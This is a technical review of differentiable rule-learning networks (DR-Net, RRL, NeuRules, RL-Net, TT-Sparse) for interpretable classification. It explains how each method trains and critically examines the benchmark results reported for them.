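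Gradient grafting can help DR-Net too. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026), DR-Net had a macro F1 score of 0.579, compared with 0.608 for GradTree and 0.670 for RRL. Training DR-Net with grafting raised its score by 0.052, and replacing grafting in RRL with the best alternative lowered RRL's score by 0.080. This suggests that DR-Net's training method accounts for part of its weak results. However, grafting lowered RL-Net's score by 0.051.

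### Accuracy, depth and rule length

In the 2021 experiments, RRL's average rank on macro F1 across 13 datasets was 2.77, level with LightGBM and just behind XGBoost at 2.69. CART's was 8.92. In 2023, RRL ranked first among 15 models across 14 datasets, with an average rank of 2.50. Training took between 16 seconds and seven and a half hours per dataset in 2021, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that RRL has no clear advantage over XGBoost in accuracy or training time. When Xu and colleagues re-tested RRL with a limit of ten rules, its average F1 was 0.75, slightly above RIPPER's but below that of NeuRules.

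Extra layers let the network represent complicated rules compactly, but the rules get longer when written out. If every node has five inputs, a node in the first layer stands for five conditions, one in the second for up to 25 and one in the third for up to 125. Mixing ANDs and ORs can lengthen the rules further. For example, "(A or B) and (C or D)" has four conditions, but as a set of if-then rules it becomes "A and C", "A and D", "B and C" and "B and D", which have eight in total. For n such pairs, the compact form has 2n conditions and the rule set has n × 2ⁿ, so ten pairs go from 20 conditions to 10,240.

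Wang and colleagues measure complexity by counting the connections in the network. This is fair to models that reuse parts, but it understates how much a person has to read, because a node that feeds ten rules counts once although its conditions appear in all ten. RRL's rules averaged 2.1 conditions on a wine dataset, 12.4 on Connect-4, 34.5 on pictures of clothing and 38.3 on data about Facebook pages.

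The number of rules can be a greater obstacle than their length. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) compared RRL with another network that learns rules. On the three datasets where the two were about equally accurate, the other network needed fewer than 30 rules on average, while RRL needed 5 to 50 times as many. The paper suggests that this may be because RRL's voting layer lets many rules each make a small adjustment to the total. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with the rules that have the largest weights. These show the main influences, but many small weights can together outweigh a large one, so reading only those rules isn't enough to check an individual decision. A stronger penalty during training reduces the number of rules, and on the Alzheimer's data this lowered the F1 score little, if at all. The six-rule model scored 0.87, while the models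 in the main comparison averaged 0.85.

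## NeuRules: learning thresholds, rules and their order together

DR-Net and RRL fix their candidate thresholds before training, and their rules have no order. With NeuRules, Xu and colleagues train a rule list in which gradient descent adjusts the thresholds, the conditions in each rule and the order of the rules all at once. Their example predicts heart disease:

```
if no chest pain and no chest pain during exercise
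   and ST depression between 0.88 and 5.24, then disease
else if no chest pain and age between 45.5 and 66.4
   and female, then disease
else if resting blood pressure below 151 and ST depression
   below 2.65 and thal normal, then no disease
...
else disease
```

ST depression is a reading from an electrocardiogram, and thal is the result of a heart scan. Every rule has its own interval for every feature, a weight that switches each interval on or off, a prediction, and a priority that sets its place in the list.

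### Soft intervals

Each condition tests whether a feature x lies between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. The soft version at temperature T is the middle bin of a Deep Neural Decision Tree with cut points a and b. That tree scores its three bins x, 2x − a and 3x − a − b, and the softmax gives the middle one a share of

$$\frac{e^{(2x-a)/T}}{e^{x/T}+e^{(2x-a)/T}+e^{(3x-a-b)/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(a-x)/T}+e^{(x-b)/T}}$$

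Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives the right-hand side, which is the formula in NeuRules. With balances measured in units of 10,000, an applicant with a balance of 12,000 gets 0.73 for the condition "balance between 10,000 and 50,000" at a temperature of 0.2, and 0.98 at 0.05.

NeuRules gives each rule one interval per feature, so ten rules on 20 features need only 200 intervals. Unlike the other model, it doesn't build a grid of every combination of bins, so a threshold in one rule doesn't divide the applicants in any other.

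### An AND that can still learn when a condition fails

To combine the conditions of a rule, Xu and colleagues start from a weighted harmonic mean. If condition j has the soft value πⱼ and the weight wⱼ, which can't be negative, the rule's output is

$$h = \frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sum_j w_j/\pi_j}$$

If all conditions hold, the output is 1. If a condition with a positive weight fails completely, its 1/πⱼ is infinite and the output is 0, as in a logical AND. A condition with a weight of 0 has no influence. For two conditions with equal weights and values of 0.9 and 0.6, the output is 2/(1.11 + 1.67) = 0.72.

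The problem is that the gradient with respect to the weights can be close to zero. Suppose a rule requires a high balance and an age above 26, both with a weight of 1. For a 22-year-old applicant with a high balance, the age condition is close to 0. Halving its weight would barely change the output, because its 1/π is so large that it still dominates the sum. Gradient descent therefore has almost no signal that dropping the age condition would help.

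Xu and colleagues add a small slack η to each condition's value:

$$h = \frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sum_j w_j\,\frac{1+\eta}{\pi_j+\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The table uses a deliberately large ε of 0.1 and assumes the balance condition holds fully. The slopes are with respect to the weight of the age condition.

| Value of the age condition | Output, no slack | Slope, no slack | Output, slack | Slope, slack |
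|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | −0.111 | 0.688 | −0.117 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | −0.0097 | 0.108 | −0.088 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | −0.0001 | 0.091 | −0.083 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.091 | −0.083 |

When one condition fails completely and the others hold, the output with slack is ε/(ε + w), where w is the failed condition's weight. Its slope with respect to w is −ε/(ε + w)², which gets steeper as w falls, so a condition that starts to drop out tends to drop out faster.

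Xu and colleagues write that without slack the gradients vanish for both the weights and the conditions. This isn't quite right for the failed condition, since in the example the slope of the output with respect to that condition's value approaches 2. But that slope helps little in practice, because the value hardly changes with the condition's thresholds when the applicant is far outside the interval.

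### Pruning without a penalty on length

The slack also prunes conditions. The derivation by Xu and colleagues shows that a larger weight on a failed condition lowers the rule's output. The weight therefore shrinks only if a higher output would reduce the loss, not at every update as they state. If the rule approves applicants, the weight on age falls when the bank should approve the 22-year-old and rises when it should deny the application. A condition therefore stays in the rule if it mostly excludes people for whom the rule would be wrong. DR-Net needs a separate penalty on the number of conditions, whereas NeuRules prunes them through the prediction loss.

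This pruning misses conditions that hold for nearly everyone, because their weights get almost no gradient. A rule can therefore keep an interval that excludes nobody, and someone has to delete it by hand.

NeuRules penalizes a rule when its coverage, the average share of the data that it decides, falls below a minimum or exceeds a maximum. The penalty is the squared distance from the limit, averaged over the rules. Xu and colleagues set the minimum to 20% and the maximum to 90%. Ten rules cannot all meet that minimum, because their shares add up to 100% and average 10%. The penalty is then smallest when each rule decides a tenth of the cases, so it pushes the model to spread its decisions evenly and keep all its rules in use. The user must choose the number of rules in advance, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation.

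### Learned priorities and Gumbel noise

A strict list uses the matching rule with the highest priority. This choice is another hard step without a useful slope, so NeuRules multiplies each rule's output by its priority and applies a softmax to the products. Suppose three rules have priorities of 3, 2 and 1, and an applicant matches only the last two. The products are 0, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the prediction is a blend of the three rules, with weights of 9%, 67% and 24%. At 0.1, the second rule's weight is more than 99.9%.

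NeuRules also adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each product before the softmax, a combination called the Gumbel-Softmax. The noise occasionally gives a low-priority rule the largest weight, so that training doesn't settle too early on the rules that happen to rank highest.

Lowering the temperature makes the model select only the rule with the highest noisy score, but it doesn't remove the noise. In the example, the second rule has the highest noisy score 67% of the time at any temperature. With Gumbel noise, this probability always equals the rule's noiseless share at temperature 1. The choice becomes reliable only if training also moves the priorities apart. With priorities of 30, 20 and 10, the second rule would be chosen more than 99.9% of the time.

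*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* tested such noise in FLARE, a model that normally learns its conditions by gradient grafting. In a version with 40 rules, training with the noise instead of grafting raised the average number of conditions tried per rule from 4.6 to 7.3, and macro F1 from 0.740 to 0.751. The Gumbel method without the noise gave no such improvement. The gain disappeared in a larger version that averages eight models, probably because the eight models together cover conditions that a single model misses.

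### From the soft model to a strict list

Xu and colleagues hold both temperatures constant for the first half of training, then lower the conditions' temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 and the rule list's from 1 to 0.1. The printed procedure divides by twice the number of epochs instead of half the number, so a literal implementation would complete only a quarter of each decrease, ending at 0.16 and 0.78.

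At the end, Xu and colleagues make every interval hard, drop the noise, sort the rules by priority and keep each condition whose weight is above 0. This last step can change predictions. With an ε of 0.001, a failed condition with a weight of 0.001 only halves the soft rule's output, but it switches the rule off in the strict list. They show that soft and hard rule outputs get closer as the temperature falls, but they don't report how many predictions the conversion changes.

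Training NeuRules with hard predictions from the start would avoid the conversion, but it did not improve macro F1. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* retrained the model with three kinds of straight-through estimator, and macro F1 fell from 0.640 to between 0.526 and 0.596. With gradient grafting, it was 0.629.

### RL-Net: an order fixed in advance

An earlier network, RL-Net, also learns a rule list but never changes the order of its rules. In *RL-Net*, Dierckx, Veroneze and Nijssen reuse DR-Net's first layer, in which each neuron is one rule, and add a layer with fixed weights. Neuron k of this added layer subtracts the outputs of all earlier rules from the output of rule k and replaces a negative result with 0. If the second and third of three rules hold, the results are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second rule counts. A default neuron subtracts the outputs of all the rules from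 1. The last layer learns which class each rule predicts.

RL-Net's fixed order limits training but not which lists it can represent, because any rule could form at any position. To move a good rule from fifth place to first, gradient descent would have to rebuild it in the first slot, while NeuRules only has to raise its priority. RL-Net also needs thresholds chosen before training, which turn the 14 features of the Adult income data into 128 yes-or-no inputs.

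Dierckx and colleagues trained each network ten times because some runs got stuck. On two datasets, RL-Net's accuracy varied by up to 10 points between runs, and on a chess dataset, DR-Net's varied by up to 35 points. RIPPER was usually slightly more accurate than either network on two-class problems.

### Results with ten rules

On 22 two-class datasets, with a limit of ten rules, NeuRules had an average weighted F1 of 0.79. RL-Net averaged 0.77, and CLASSY, a search method that favours rule lists with a compact description, averaged 0.76. RIPPER, a method from 1995, averaged 0.73, but a score of 0.03 on the juvenile offending dataset lowered its average. Without that dataset, NeuRules averages 0.796 and RIPPER 0.774, a difference of about 0.02.

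Whether NeuRules outperforms RL-Net depends on the type of feature. NeuRules was ahead by 0.01 to 0.11 on the four datasets with only numerical features. RL-Net was ahead by 0.02 or 0.03 on the three with only yes-or-no features, where there are no thresholds to learn. This suggests that learning the thresholds matters more than learning the order.

Thresholds chosen in advance can still work well. A Bayesian rule list method that uses them beat NeuRules on 6 of the 18 datasets it finished, including two of the four with only numerical features. Its rules averaged 1.9 conditions, compared with 7.9 for NeuRules.

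### What happens when a part is missing

Xu and colleagues reran NeuRules on 20 of the datasets, changing one part at a time. The last column, calculated from the class sizes, shows the score of a model that always predicts "no".

| Dataset | Complete | No slack | Fixed order | Evenly spaced thresholds | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Credit Card | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
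| Juvenile | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Phoneme | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Ring | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.74 | |

Without slack, the model scores the same as always answering "no" on 17 of the 20 datasets. It apparently learned nothing there, as one would expect if the weights get no gradient. The slack is therefore essential for training. Xu and colleagues also compare rule lengths with and without it, but most of the models without slack had failed to train, so it is hard to tell how much the slack shortens the rules.

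Fixing the order lowered the average score by 0.05, but on 13 datasets the score changed by at most 0.03. On four of the datasets in the table, the fixed-order model scored the same as always answering "no". RL-Net also has a fixed order and scored 0.71 to 0.87 on those four, so a fixed order alone can't explain the failure. The Gumbel noise may be responsible, since the gaps between fixed priorities can't grow to exceed it. The 0.05 drop probably overstates the value of learning the order.

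Evenly spaced thresholds also lowered the score by 0.05. Quantile thresholds, which put equal numbers of rows in each bin, lowered it by 0.14, but this figure isn't reliable. Android Malware and Phishing contain only yes-or-no features, yet their scores fell from 0.93 to 0.33 and from 0.90 to 0.40, so the data preparation must have damaged those features. K-means clustering, a third way of choosing thresholds, has results identical to the quantile results on every dataset, so one set was probably copied over the other. The paper's text gives a loss of only 0.03 for k-means.

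### Six datasets with more classes

For problems with more than two classes, Xu and colleagues allowed five rules per class, or 45 for the nine classes of Yeast.

| Dataset | NeuRules | RL-Net | CLASSY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Ecoli | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Iris | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Penguins | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Satellite images | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Yeast | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
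| Average, recomputed | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Average, as printed | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The printed averages leave out Yeast, the hardest dataset for NeuRules and RL-Net. Including it lowers all three averages but increases NeuRules' lead over RL-Net from 0.06 to 0.08.

### Reading the tenth rule

Dierckx and colleagues prefer rule lists to rule sets because each prediction in a list comes from a single rule, even with many classes, so no vote is needed when rules overlap.

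However, the prediction also depends on that rule's place in the list. Take a 50-year-old woman with no chest pain, an ST depression of 0.5, a blood pressure of 120 and a normal thal result. She matches the third rule in the heart disease list, which predicts no disease. But she also matches the second rule, which comes earlier, so the list predicts disease and a doctor who read only the third rule would get the wrong answer.

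The tenth rule in a list applies only to people for whom the first nine failed. The median NeuRules rule has four conditions, and if every rule has four, 36 conditions come before the tenth rule. To explain one person's prediction from that rule, a reader needs 13 facts: one failed condition from each of the nine earlier rules and the four conditions that hold in the tenth. Describing everyone the tenth rule covers is much harder, because each earlier rule can fail on any of its four conditions, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 ways to pick one failed condition from each.

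Later rules can also look wrong when read alone. For example, "if age under 30, then approve" may be sensible for the few applicants that the first nine rules did not match, but describe young applicants as a whole poorly.

### Two re-tests

*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* tuned every method on 42 datasets, and NeuRules no longer led the older methods. Its macro F1 was 0.658, compared with 0.659 for RL-Net, 0.666 for RIPPER, 0.686 for CLASSY and 0.735 for CART. CART's trees could be up to 32 levels deep, so it may have scored higher by using trees that are harder to read, but that doesn't explain why RIPPER and CLASSY also scored higher than NeuRules.

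The choice of measure may explain part of it. Macro F1 gives rare classes more weight than the weighted F1 that Xu and colleagues used, and the coverage penalty may make rare classes harder to learn. If 2% of patients have a disease, a rule that picks out only those patients has a coverage of 2%, below the minimum of 5% to 30% that the re-test allowed. On a second collection of datasets, where the measure for two-class problems was AUC, NeuRules beat RL-Net by 0.739 to 0.692.

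*TT-Sparse*, which presents a competing network built from small truth tables, also compares models by AUC. NeuRules ranked fifth of nine readable models on 14 two-class datasets and second of six on seven datasets with more classes, ahead of RL-Net both times. The TT-Sparse researchers all have ties to a company that sells products based on their network, so they had an interest in the outcome.

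Their figures for rule complexity seem to contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that NeuRules learns short rules. It had more than 200 conditions on 9 of the 14 two-class datasets, including 413 on income data, 781 on German Credit and 902 on a bank's marketing data.

Most of the difference comes from what the two groups counted. Xu and colleagues report conditions per rule, with a median of 4 and a mean of 7.9, in lists of at most ten rules for two-class problems. TT-Sparse's figures are totals for the whole model, and the lists could have up to 80 rules. At 7.9 conditions per rule, ten rules would contain 79 conditions and 80 rules would contain 632. The 902 conditions on the bank data would be about 11 per rule if the list had 80 rules, but the paper doesn't report the number of rules. The treatment of intervals also matters, since Xu and colleagues count "age between 45.5 and 66.4" as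 one condition although it contains two comparisons.

Model selection also favoured long lists. The re-test chose the number of rules by AUC on validation data, with no penalty for length. A strict list gives the same probability to everyone decided by the same rule, so ten rules can produce at most ten different probabilities. A list of 80 rules can rank people much more finely, which can raise AUC. Selecting lists by their yes-or-no decisions would favour length less.

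CLASSY illustrates how much the total number of conditions depends on the number of rules. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, its rules averaged 2.9 conditions, less than half NeuRules's average. But in the re-test, CLASSY had more conditions in total than NeuRules on six of the two-class datasets, including 1,348 compared with 186 on road safety data.

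## TT-Sparse: small truth tables and when to prune

DR-Net and NeuRules begin with rules that may contain any number of conditions, and training then removes the conditions that don't help. *TT-Sparse*, by Hans Soegeng, Sarthak Modi and Thomas Peyrin, instead limits each node of the network in advance to k inputs, where k is a small number such as 6. With so few inputs, one can list every combination with its output in a truth table and turn the table into a formula. Peyrin and Soegeng also worked on an earlier paper on this idea, *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023), which extracted rules from a kind of network first developed for formal verification. All three TT-Sparse researchers have ties to Implicant, a company that sells products based on the method, and they ran the comparisons with other rule learners themselves.

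### From weights to a formula

Every input to a node is 0 or 1. TT-Sparse gives each numerical feature four to six thresholds, spaced so that about equal numbers of training rows fall between them, and gives each category its own input. As in DR-Net and RRL, the thresholds don't change during training.

A node multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds an offset, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0. Suppose k is 3 and a node in a loan model has weights of 1.2 for a high balance, 0.9 for a steady job and −0.8 for an existing loan, with an offset of −0.5. Three inputs have 2³ = 8 combinations:

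| High balance | Steady job | Existing loan | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The four rows with an output of 1 already form a rule set with 12 conditions. Quine-McCluskey minimisation, a procedure from the 1950s, shortens it by merging rows that differ in a single input. For example, an applicant with a high balance and no loan gets a 1 with or without a steady job, so those two rows become "high balance and no existing loan". The procedure merges until no more pairs fit together, then drops any term whose rows the other terms already cover. Here it ends with six conditions:

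```
high balance and steady job
or high balance and no existing loan
or steady job and no existing loan
```

A person would probably describe this as "at least two of the following: high balance, steady job, no existing loan". Formulas made of ANDs and ORs have no short way to express a count, and they grow quickly with the number of inputs. "At least 3 of 6" takes 60 conditions, and "at least 5 of 10" takes 1,260.

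A truth-table node that thresholds one weighted sum can't represent every logical function of its inputs, although the paper's introduction says truth-table nodes can. For example, no choice of weights makes it output 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds and 0 otherwise. In the appendix, these nodes could fit only 104 (40.6%) of the 256 possible functions of three inputs. Adding a hidden layer to each node made all 256 possible, but the simpler node predicted better on 24 of 27 real datasets. The hidden layer also made the models for two-class problems longer, adding 43 to their score on the paper's complexity measure. The restriction therefore seems to do little harm in practice, and several nodes combined can express functions that a single node can't.

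### Choosing the inputs with a soft top-k

Each node stores a weight and a separate selection score for every available input. To make a prediction, it uses the k inputs with the highest scores. This choice has no useful slope, so TT-Sparse applies the straight-through idea and computes gradients from a soft version, in which input i gets the share

$$y_i = \sigma\left(\frac{s_i}{\tau} + c\right)$$

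Here sᵢ is the input's score, τ is the temperature, and c is the one number that makes the shares add up to k. TT-Sparse finds c by halving an interval about 25 times. With k = 3 and five available inputs, the shares might look like this:

| Input | Score | Selected | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 0.1 | Share at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high balance | 2 | yes | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| steady job | 1 | yes | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
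| existing loan | 0.5 | yes | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| homeowner | 0.4 | no | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| age at most 25 | −1 | no | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppose a 40-year-old homeowner has a high balance, an existing loan and no steady job. The node's total is −0.1, so it outputs 0. Let the slope of the loss with respect to the total be −1, so that raising the total would reduce the loss. The existing loan lowers the total by 0.8, while "homeowner", whose stored weight is 0.7, would have raised it by that amount. With a temperature of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the score for the loan falls from 0.5 to 0.32 and the score for "homeowner" rises from 0.4 to 0.58, so the node now uses "homeowner" instead of the loan. The score for a high balance barely changes because its share is so close to 1 that the sigmoid is nearly flat.

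An older approach gives each node k slots, and each slot chooses an input through its own softmax. Two slots can choose the same input, which wastes one of them, and the node needs k times as many scores. Soegeng and colleagues found that their model generally predicted worse with slots than with the soft top-k.

### Rules inside a weighted score

The last layer of TT-Sparse takes a weighted sum of the formulas' outputs and the original features. For a two-class problem, a sigmoid turns this sum into a probability, which makes the model a logistic regression whose inputs include learned rules.

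One of the models printed in the paper predicts heart disease:

| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.04 |
| Non-anginal chest pain | −0.83 |
| Chest pain during exercise | 0.97 |
| Flat ST slope | 1.13 |
| (Cholesterol below 167.63 and ST depression at least 3) or (no typical angina and ST depression at least 3) or (neither typical nor atypical angina and cholesterol below 167.63) | 1.40 |
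| (Maximum heart rate at least 177.25 and ST depression below 2.25) or (atypical angina and cholesterol below 224.88) | −1.03 |

One example patient has chest pain during exercise, a flat ST slope, a cholesterol of 240, an ST depression of 1.5, a maximum heart rate of 130 and the chest pain type "asymptomatic". The total is −1.04 + 0.97 + 1.13 = 1.06, which gives a 74% probability of disease. If the cholesterol were 150, the first long rule would hold and the probability would rise to 92%.

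A doctor would find that strange, since high cholesterol is the known risk factor. A likely explanation is that common versions of this dataset record missing cholesterol readings as 0, so the rule may partly detect patients whose cholesterol nobody measured. The model is short enough for a reader to find this problem, though they have to spot it among the seven conditions of one formula.

TT-Sparse measures complexity as the number of rules plus the number of logical operators. A rule with four conditions has three operators, so it adds 4 to the total, and the total equals the number of conditions. The printed examples also add 1 for the starting value, so the heart model, with 14 conditions, has a complexity of 15. The paper doesn't apply this measure consistently to other methods. Its NeuRules example has 5 rules and 12 conditions but a listed complexity of 17.

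A raw measurement multiplied by a weight also counts as a single condition. The printed iris model has a complexity of 7, and four of its six conditions are plain petal and sepal measurements. Its only rule is "petal length at least 5.76 or petal width at least 1.87". The model is mostly linear, and a reader has to do arithmetic with four measurements to check a prediction.

### Results on 28 datasets

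Soegeng and colleagues compared TT-Sparse with eight other readable models on 14 two-class datasets, and with fewer models on seven multiclass datasets and seven regression problems. The strongest competitor, RuleFit, extracts rules from an ensemble of trees and predicts with a weighted sum of those rules and the raw features. GLRM also uses a weighted sum of rules, but builds them by column generation. The black-box reference was TabM, one of the leading neural networks when TabArena launched.

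The table gives AUC, with complexity in brackets. It shows only some of the datasets, including those where TT-Sparse did poorly.

| Dataset | TT-Sparse | Another readable model | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.931 (11) | RuleFit 0.915 (34) | 0.924 |
| COMPAS | 0.730 (9) | RuleFit 0.727 (31) | 0.731 |
| Bank marketing | 0.910 (112) | CLASSY 0.904 (370) | 0.935 |
| California housing | 0.931 (62) | RuleFit 0.926 (131) | 0.967 |
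| Eye movements | 0.631 (76) | GLRM 0.628 (16) | 0.680 |
| Covertype | 0.855 (194) | RuleFit 0.847 (39) | 0.980 |
| Road safety | 0.776 (236) | RRL 0.829 (119) | 0.885 |
| Car (4 classes) | 0.990 (252) | CLASSY 0.973 (136) | 1.000 |
| Ecoli (5 classes) | 0.966 (148) | NeuRules 0.934 (201) | 0.963 |

TT-Sparse had the best average rank on two-class problems, 1.53, followed by RuleFit with 3.07 and GLRM with 3.6. These averages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they seem to cover 15 datasets, although the paper lists 14. On every problem with more than two classes, TT-Sparse had the highest AUC of the readable models.

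Among the two-class datasets, TT-Sparse's clearest loss was on road safety, where RRL, NeuRules and CLASSY all had a higher AUC. RRL and NeuRules also had shorter models. On eye movements and Covertype, a model about a fifth as long came within 0.01 of TT-Sparse's AUC.

Regression was measured by R², the share of the variation that a model explains. RuleFit was slightly better overall and scored higher on four of the seven datasets. On the crime-rate dataset, which has 127 features, RuleFit explained 65% of the variation, while TT-Sparse explained only 36% with a model several times as long.

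Soegeng and colleagues treat a complexity of 50 as the most that people can follow. Their models exceeded that limit on 20 of the 28 datasets. The short models in the table come from Heart and COMPAS, and most of the other short ones also come from small datasets, such as penguins and wine.

TT-Sparse beat TabM on five two-class datasets, but four of them had at most 200 test rows, so a few patients or borrowers can change which model scores higher. Every run used the same test rows, so the reported errors reflect variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test rows. TabM led by 0.08 to 0.12 on Covertype, electricity prices, road safety and the board game jungle chess, which all have more than 38,000 rows.

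Soegeng and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the reported models, and the accounts don't quite match. According to the appendix, they chose each model's settings by AUC or R² on validation data, but according to the main text, the tables show the settings with the best trade-off between performance and complexity. The difference matters because low complexity is more impressive in a model that wasn't selected for it.

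It's also unclear how much of the lead comes from the truth tables. The three methods with the best average ranks on two-class problems all add up weighted rules, which helps AUC because many small weights can rank people finely. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* found weighting to be the main factor in such models. There, 100 random rules with learned weights had a higher macro F1 than RRL, and refitting the weights of RRL's own rules raised its score from 67.0 to 71.3. On the two-class problems in TabArena, plain logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.817, the same as RuleFit and well above RRL (0.767) and NeuRules (0.739).

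TT-Sparse contains a logistic regression on the original features, and removing these direct connections made it worse. The baselines don't include logistic regression alone, which would have shown what the rules add. Still, weighting doesn't fully explain TT-Sparse's results. When Soegeng and colleagues replaced its nodes with those of a lookup-table network and kept a weighted last layer, the average rank worsened to 7.13 and the complexity was at least 340 on every two-class dataset.

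### Limiting inputs early or pruning later

To find out whether the limit on inputs matters, Soegeng and colleagues replaced it with three general ways of making a network sparse. One used L0 masks, as in DR-Net. Another used an L1 penalty followed by pruning. The last kept only the largest weights. These are the results on Heart:

| Method | AUC | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| At most k inputs per node from the start | 0.931 | 11 |
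| L0 masks | 0.893 | 55 |
| L1 penalty, then pruning | 0.902 | 155 |
| Keeping the largest weights | 0.904 | 321 |

The limit gave the most accurate model and the shortest, by a factor of five. Soegeng and colleagues attribute this to top-k selection, which keeps the network sparse for every prediction, both during and after training. Each node therefore learns weights for the same few inputs that will appear in its formula. If a node first learns to use 40 inputs, each may carry a little of the information, and removing most of them later damages what the node has learned.

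A penalty on the whole network also doesn't stop a single node from keeping many inputs. A node with six inputs has a truth table of 64 rows, and one with 25 inputs has more than 33 million. Nodes with too many inputs may explain why rule extraction failed on Abalone, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish. With L0 masks of moderate strength, Soegeng and colleagues couldn't extract rules from any model, and with very strong masks the model explained almost none of the variation.

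A separate experiment supports part of this reasoning. In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) trained networks on artificial problems built from two-input functions. Networks that started with the right connections needed far fewer examples than fully connected networks or networks with L1 or L0 penalties, which had to learn the structure from the data. So the penalties often failed to find the sparse structure.

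Zhou and colleagues also tested a network that learns its connections together with its weights. They measured the area under the curve of prediction error against the amount of training data, which is smaller when a network learns from fewer examples. On 32 randomly generated problems, this area was 27% smaller than for fully connected networks. But fully connected networks did better when the answer depended on a single function of many inputs at once, where one would expect a limit of k inputs to hurt. The experiment did not measure the length of the rules.

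Evidence from finance suggests the opposite. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, shortened a model that multiplies features together, each raised to a learned power. For loan defaults, the full formula had 42 features and the short version had seven. They compared pruning after training with keeping the formula sparse during training. On four datasets, both methods kept nearly the same features and scored about the same.

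The kind of model probably explains the difference. The logarithm of such a product is a weighted sum, so deleting a feature with a small power can only change the score a little. If the deleted powers are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 and every feature lies between 0.5 and 2, the product changes by at most about 7%. In a node with a threshold, a small change can flip the output. In the loan node, a change of just over 0.1 in the total does this for everyone with a high balance, an existing loan and no steady job. Pruning late therefore seems riskier for networks of hard rules than for a single smooth formula.

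TT-Sparse had the best trade-off on all four datasets that Soegeng and colleagues tested, which covered two-class, multi-class and regression problems, so the Heart result is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in AUC on Heart are less certain than the differences in length, because the test set has only about 184 patients, which makes an AUC near 0.93 uncertain by about 0.02.

The figure of 11 is unstable. The paper gives it a standard error of 15, which is impossible because the standard error of a non-negative count can't exceed its average. If 15 is actually the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have produced a model with a complexity above 25, though that model would still be much shorter than the alternatives.

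The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because TT-Sparse prunes late as well. After training, it deletes the connections with the smallest weights, trains the remaining weights further and repeats. This can remove inputs that a node selected during training but can't add new ones. Removing the existing loan from the example node, with the other weights unchanged, leaves "high balance or steady job", which has two conditions instead of six. Deleting an input only requires setting its weight to zero, whereas in a stored lookup table, half of the entries would have to become copies of the other half.

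The results on the four datasets support limiting inputs first and pruning afterwards, rather than relying on a penalty. The results aren't enough to tell how much each step contributes. Finding that out would require introducing the same limit at different points in training, with the same pruning at the end.

### Are the shortened rules exact?

Soegeng and colleagues describe the conversion from network to rules as exact. Listing the truth table is exact, since it covers every combination of inputs a node can get. The next step, minimisation, may not be, because TT-Sparse lets it choose any output for "don't-care" terms, the combinations that don't occur in the training data.

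Suppose no applicant in the training data had a high balance and an existing loan but no steady job. The network gives such an applicant a 0. If the minimisation changes this entry to 1, the formula shrinks from six conditions to three:

```
high balance
or steady job and no existing loan
```

If the training data also lacked people with a steady job, a low balance and no loan, the formula could shrink to "high balance". Each version agrees with the network on every training row. But for an applicant with a high balance, a loan and no steady job, the node outputs 0 and the formula gives 1. If the last layer gives this node a weight of 1.4 and the rest of the score is −0.5, the network gives a 38% probability of approval and the rules give 71%.

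Much of the brevity depends on this freedom, which cut the average node from 19.2 conditions to 7.1 at k = 6. The longer rules match the network on all inputs, while the shorter ones are guaranteed to match it only on combinations seen in training. The paper acknowledges this limit, but its abstract claims an exact conversion without qualification.

Some of the shortening is harmless because some combinations can't occur. A balance can't be above 20,000 without being above 10,000, and a patient's chest pain can't be both typical and atypical angina. If a node uses three thresholds on the same feature, only four of the eight combinations are possible. The average doesn't separate impossible combinations from rare ones.

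A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how often a new person will have a combination that never appeared in training. A combination with probability p is missing from n training rows with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to that chance, which is at most about 1/(2.72n). A six-input node has 64 combinations, so the total per node is at most 3.2% with the 734 training patients in Heart and below 0.1% with the 36,000 training rows of the bank data. The calculation assumes that new cases come from the same population and that the node's inputs were chosen independently of the training data, which isn't quite true. A hospital with different patients could see unfamiliar combinations far more often.

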